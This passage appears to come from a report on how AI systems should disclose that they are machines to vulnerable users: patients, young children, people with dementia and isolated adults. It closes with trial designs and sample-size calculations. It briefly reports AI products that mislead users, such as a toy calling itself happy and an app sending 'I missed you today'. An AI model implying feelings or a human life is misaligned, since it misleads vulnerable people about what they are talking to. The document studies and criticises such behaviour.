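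A lasting cue is useful only if real people don't produce it too. Several readers thought the samples sounded like a bad connection. If so, a grandson ringing from a train might sound like a machine. Another reader suggested making AI voices less expressive instead, but that would be worse. *Can You Tell It's AI?* found that listeners already take monotone speech for AI, so they misjudge people who speak that way. Most listeners labelled five of its eight human recordings as AI.

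Patients may not want a robotic voice either. The group in London preferred a natural, human-sounding voice that spoke more slowly, and one member said it made answering easier. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent*, compared real calls from two versions of Dora. When asked how they were, patients tended to give the older version a flat "good". The newer version had a more natural voice, and patients gave it fuller answers and thanked it. One asked how it was, and another said they were okay "apart from dry eyes", which is useful information for an eye clinic.

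The developers had changed the voice, the timing, the language model and its instructions all at once, so the study can't show which change mattered. The thanks also don't show that anyone mistook Dora for a person. In the published extracts, patients still paused for more than a second before answering the newer version, which would be a long silence between two people.

For a hospital call, a clear, slow voice with a spoken notice is the safer choice for now. Light ring modulation is worth testing in a trial that measures both how many words patients can make out and whether they recognise that the caller is a machine. Schneier and Raghavan accept that ring modulation would do nothing against criminals.

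### A talking toy for a five-year-old

Researchers filmed 14 young children in London as they played with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs on generative AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, when a five-year-old told Gabbo, "I love you," the toy answered with "a friendly reminder" to keep to "the guidelines provided", a reply that would confuse even most adults. When a three-year-old said, "I'm sad," Gabbo misheard and called itself "a happy little bot", which disclosed that it was a machine but also claimed that it had a feeling.

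A better notice would be "I'm a toy with a computer inside. I can talk and tell stories. I don't get hungry, sad or lonely." It names feelings the toy doesn't have, because explaining how a robot works has made little difference to children. What a description leaves out may matter too. In *The Minds That Matter*, children felt more affinity for robots that researchers described as having any kind of human-like mind. Most of the descriptions covered only what each robot could do, and the paper acknowledges that children may have assumed the robots had other abilities.

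The best evidence for this wording comes from older children, who heard far more of it. Van Straten and colleagues told eight- and nine-year-olds what the Nao robot lacked, in explanations that ran to 512 words in about 12 minutes. Those children rated how alive the robot was at 1.79 out of 5, compared with 2.95 among the others. The toy's notice has 20 words, so it would have to be repeated on many days to approach that amount, and the child hearing it is three or four years younger.

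The experimenter said that robots can only say what someone has put into their computer. That would also be wrong for a toy like Gabbo, because a language model composes new replies.

A parent should give the explanation before the toy is switched on. Van Straten and colleagues had an adult speak because children find adults more credible, and because a robot that explains its own nature may seem self-aware. The toy can then repeat the notice at the start of each day's play. If the child says that she loves it, it could reply, "That's a kind thing to say. I'm a toy, so I can't love people. Shall we make a picture for someone you love?" The answer to "Are you real?" needs care because a toy is a real object but not a living one. The toy could say, "I'm a real toy, but I'm not alive, and I'm not a person."

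Notices shouldn't interrupt make-believe. When a three-year-old offered the toy Gabbo an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. "Thank you! Let's pretend I'm opening it" would have continued the game without implying that the toy could really open a present.

The Cambridge researchers advise parents to play alongside their children, talk about what the toy says and keep it in a shared room. A leaflet in the box could include this advice and suggest a question to ask the child at tea time, such as "Does Gabbo need any supper?" It should also explain where the recordings go, since the researchers found the privacy practices of many such toys unclear. Shared play also requires a better toy, because Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's.

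### A voice companion in a dementia unit

Margaret may understand a notice but forget it before the conversation ends, so an AI companion for her should rely on cues she doesn't have to remember, starting with its body.

A mechanical appearance helps people recognize a robot as a machine, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues conclude from their review that hard plastic often breaks the illusion that a humanoid robot is alive. Yet one resident thought the plastic humanoid Pepper must be "eleven or twelve years old", and another found it "saggy" in sleep mode. Residents said a robot called Miro might be sick when it was off, and described a motionless robot dog as dead. Disclosure therefore also needs to cover times when the machine is inactive. A sign that reads "The computer is off" would be a cheap precaution.

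People seem to prefer animal-like robots, even though these are among the easiest to mistake for something alive. Green, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, surveyed 11 people with dementia, 90 relatives and friends who cared for someone with it, and a few professionals. Carers generally expected animal-like robots to be the most acceptable and worried that humanoids might cause fear or anxiety.

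A companion that only talks doesn't need fur or a face. It could be a plain box with a voice to match, since respondents wanted a robot's sounds to fit its appearance. A box that looks like a radio would be familiar to an 84-year-old, but she might think the voice belongs to a real person somewhere else, as a radio voice usually does. The companion should therefore identify itself as a computer. It could say "Computer here. Hello, Margaret" at the start of every conversation and after every silence of more than ten minutes. This may upset her less than a correction would, because it doesn't contradict anything she has said, though visitors will probably tire of it.

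It should not use a woman's name or talk as if it had a childhood or an appetite. Even healthy adults were much better at spotting GPT-4.5 when it had no persona. If Margaret asks whether it is human or whether it is her daughter, it should give the gentle "no" described earlier and offer to ring Helen.

A card beside the box could show a photograph of it, rather than a cartoon robot that looks nothing like it, with the words "This is a computer. It talks. It is not a person." In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, researchers showed five women with severe dementia a picture of Telenoid, a robot through which a hidden person speaks. They explained what it was, then did so again just before the session. One of the women came to treat Telenoid as a student. A person really was talking to her, so we can't conclude much from this about whether the picture worked.

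Staff on every shift need the same short script, because what they say can undermine the card's disclosure. Carers in the reviewed studies tried to get one resident out of bed by telling her that the robot cat was waiting for her. When a woman asked whether PARO was a seal, her daughter responded by asking where her mother thought it came from. Staff could say, "It's a computer. You can talk to it if you like. It doesn't need anything from you." Someone should teach the script in person, which is how carers in the survey preferred to be trained. Only eight of the 90 relatives and friends had any experience of social robots, and only one had received training.

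Routinely asking Margaret to repeat back what the machine is would be a poor approach, because she might fail every time and notice that she was failing. A care worker can learn as much by asking her in ordinary conversation, "Who were you chatting to?"

Another option is a telepresence robot, which avoids the problem because it carries a video call from a real person. If Margaret uses one to talk to Helen, she is right to think that she is talking to Helen. People with dementia in the survey accepted telepresence robots more readily than the other robots.

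### A companion app for an isolated adult

The widow installed her chatbot herself, so she already knows it's an AI. The notice should also explain what that means: "I'm an AI. I don't miss you when you're away, and closing the app doesn't hurt me." This recommendation is an inference from the experiments with children and from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's research, in which the chatbot's instructions changed its influence but the label alone did not.

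The best time for the disclosure is when a user is about to act on a mistaken belief about the chatbot. If she writes that she can't visit her sister because the chatbot would be lonely, it could answer, "Please go if you'd like to. I don't get lonely, and I'll work just the same when you're back." The company would also have to stop the app from sending messages that contradict this, such as "I missed you today." If she asks whether the chatbot is human, it should say, "No, I'm an AI. No person is writing these messages," and add whether staff can read them.

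Nobody else should hear about her use of the app unless she chooses. She is an adult with no impairment, and a message to her sister might embarrass her into hiding her use. The app could let her name someone to contact in a crisis.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder could harm a user who is already distressed, which is an argument for delaying it. But the app would then have to recognise distress. If it misses the signs, it will send the reminder anyway, and if it detects distress too readily, it may never send one. In New York, the operator also can't postpone a reminder past the third hour of a continuing interaction. It could look for a calm moment from the second hour onwards and send the reminder at the third hour if it hasn't found one. If the user asks directly what the app is, it should answer truthfully at once, however upset she is.

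If she already accepts that the chatbot can't be lonely, an offer to help her plan the journey might do more than any notice.

### One design for everyone, or several?

If every user gets the same disclosure design, companies don't need to find out who is impaired. To tailor disclosures by diagnosis, they would have to ask users or guess from how they talk. Suppose that 50 of an app's 1,000 users have dementia, and that software flags 80 percent of them along with 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag 40 people with dementia and 95 without it, so about 70 percent of the flags would be wrong, and it would miss the other 10 people with dementia.

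Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. An extra "Computer here" notice would barely inconvenience the 95 people, but messaging their children or blocking their payments would insult them and sometimes harm them.

Questionnaires don't solve this problem. *The Re-Enchanting Machine* offers a twelve-item screener for how much mind a person attributes to AI, but it is provisional and still needs validation. Even a good version would measure the wrong thing for Margaret, who might firmly deny that computers have feelings and forget an hour later that she is talking to one.

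People in the same group also have different tastes. Of the people with dementia Green and colleagues surveyed, one called PARO "too infantile", and another thought the humanoid Pepper would be better than "a pretend seal". A notice designed for "dementia patients" as a group would suit some of them badly.

The best design is probably a common minimum, with additions that depend on the product and on what the user does. Every product would identify itself as an AI at the start, answer truthfully when asked whether it is one, and never claim to have a human life. A toy for five-year-olds would say that it is an AI in words they understand, because its maker knows who will play with it without checking anyone's age. Any user who treated the AI as a person, for example by inviting it to supper, would get a gentle correction, regardless of diagnosis. Users, or carers with the authority to decide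 for them, could turn on more frequent notices without giving a reason.

People who don't need the corrections, such as a man who uses a companion for role-play, may find them tiresome. He should be able to make them less frequent, but not to stop the companion from answering truthfully when he sincerely asks whether it is an AI.

### How to run a trial

The hospital call is the easiest place to start. Researchers could randomly assign patients to a short opening ("I'm an AI assistant") or to the fuller one above, and then measure six things:

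- **Understanding.** Straight after the call, a researcher asks, "Who was that?" before mentioning computers. She then asks something that the notice didn't cover, such as "Could you meet them at the clinic?"
- **Recall after ten minutes.** She asks again who rang.
- **Recall the next day.** A different researcher asks the same question.
- **Behaviour.** The clinic records whether the patient checks a point of advice with a nurse or pharmacist.
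- **Distress.** Researchers note hang-ups, complaints and signs of upset, during the call and afterwards.
- **False suspicion.** A week later a human nurse rings, and the patient says whether that caller was a person.

The ten-minute question may itself help patients remember, so some randomly chosen patients should get only the next-day question. The nurse's call matters because a notice that makes patients doubt real nurses could do more harm than good.

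The other products need different behavioural measures. Researchers could watch whether a child leaves real food for the toy. In the dementia unit, staff could record whether a resident saves a chair for the device at dinner. For the app, researchers could ask whether users had changed plans for the chatbot's sake. For children, *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation* (van Straten, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) provides validated questionnaires that would show how much a notice reduces affection. In the Nao experiment, children answered on a scale of rising bars and practised with statements such as "I like Brussels sprouts".

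Trials in dementia care also need a rule for withdrawing participants. Green and colleagues planned to withdraw anyone who showed uncertainty or distress, which was reasonable for a survey. A disclosure trial should also withdraw people who become distressed, but it must count them in the results, or the most upsetting notice will look harmless. It shouldn't exclude anyone for being unsure whether they are talking to a machine, because the trial is measuring that uncertainty.

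Researchers should also compare results for everyone assigned to each notice. Counting forgetting only among people who first understood a notice helps show where a group fails, but it is the wrong way to compare two notices. A better notice may get its message across to more people with weaker memories, who then forget it, and that alone could lower its recall rate among those who understood.

### How many people it would take

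Suppose that 60 percent of patients remember the next day that a computer rang after the short opening, and researchers hope for 80 percent after the fuller one. With a significance level of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the number needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 ≈ 79

so about 80 people per arm, or 160 in all. If a fifth of them can't be reached the next day, the researchers should recruit 100 per arm. Smaller effects need far more people:

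| What the trial should detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Next-day recall of 60% against 80% | 79 |
| Next-day recall of 60% against 70% | 354 |
| False suspicion of the nurse, 10% against 20% | 197 |

A trial with 80 people per arm would have only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a rise in false suspicion from 10 to 20 percent, so finding no reliable difference wouldn't show that the notice was harmless.

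In a dementia unit, residents hear one another's companions and share the same staff, so researchers would have to assign whole units rather than individual residents. If each unit has ten residents who are slightly similar to one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from about 80 to about 116 residents per arm, in 12 units. By comparison, the Madrid trial of NAO and PARO had three units for each therapy.

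Testing whether tailoring is worthwhile would take the largest trial. Suppose the fuller notice raises recall from 60 to 80 percent in one group and leaves it at 60 percent in another. To show that the groups respond differently, researchers would need about 173 people for each combination of group and notice, or nearly 700 in total.
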